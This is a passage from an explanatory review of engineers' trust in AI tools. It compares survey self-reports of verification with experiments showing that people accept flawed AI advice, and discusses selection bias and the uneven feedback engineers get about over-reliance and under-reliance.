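"Using AI" is equally broad. Only 137 of the 347 users mentioned design or generating concepts, while 232 mentioned coding or debugging. In Electronic Design's 2025 trade survey, *Engineer Feedback on Careers and AI*, the most common use was search and research, named by 43% of engineers and programmers.

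#### Why stated trust does not measure following

None of these questions measures how often engineers follow suggestions. Suppose an engineer checks every result from a tool that is right 80% of the time. The engineer accepts every right answer and catches half of the wrong ones. This engineer truthfully reports trusting AI only with verification, yet follows 90% of its suggestions. Another engineer could give the same survey answer while catching every error or none.

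Workplace rules can further separate trust from behaviour. The advertising designer, for example, distrusted the score but had to beat it. Engineers may also describe the checking their profession expects instead of what they do when a deadline is close. Larger samples don't remove this problem. *First Year Engineering Students Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) surveyed 818 students about their trust and checking, but it also relied on self-reports.

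People who distrust AI don't necessarily check its output. *96% Engineers Don't Fully Trust AI Output, Yet Only 48% Verify It*, published by Engineering Leadership, reports this gap from a survey of software developers by the software company Sonar. The 48% may differ from the 89% in Omni Calculator's survey because the two surveys covered different professions or asked different questions. People can also agree with the statement "I trust results only with verification" without checking every result.

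### Where practice and the laboratory differ

The retail studies support the laboratory finding that people contribute most when they can tell when they know better than the software. They also suggest that experiments may underestimate human judgment, because most experiments show the participant and the AI the same information, whereas merchants and packing workers sometimes know things that the software doesn't.

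Evidence on how trust changes is mixed. The designer who gave up on the model after one absurd score reacted as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict, since they found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err. But another designer said their trust rose when an advertisement did well and fell when it did badly. In the truss experiment, good performance by the AI did not raise students' confidence in it. People who work with a system for years may have more reason to revise a bad first impression than students who use it for one session.

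Tao and colleagues found that students accepted fewer flawed suggestions when they had to write down their reasons, but this requirement may work less well in practice. At the advertising company, "it has a winning score" was an acceptable reason. If an engineering firm accepts "the software recommended it" on a design form, requiring a reason may do little to encourage checking.

Engineers report more caution with AI than experiments have found in other groups. Nearly nine in ten AI users in Omni Calculator's survey said they trust results only after verification. In two experiments, however, participants accepted most of the wrong advice they received. These were Tao and colleagues' students, when they did not have to give reasons, and the people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot. Engineers may well be more careful than these participants, who were working on different tasks, but a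 survey can't establish that.

Selection bias affects almost all of this evidence. Companies decide which records to share, and designers who can't tolerate a system may leave before anyone interviews them. Case reports describe only flaws that somebody found, so they leave out cases such as an engineer accepting an undersized wire and never learning of the mistake.

The missing answers are a harder problem, because some errors are easier to notice at work than others. If an engineer accepts a bracket that is too weak, it may crack and prompt an investigation. If the engineer rejects a lighter bracket that was strong enough, the heavier one works and nobody has a reason to revisit the decision. Engineers may therefore get far more feedback about over-reliance than about under-reliance, and become more cautious than the software's record justifies.
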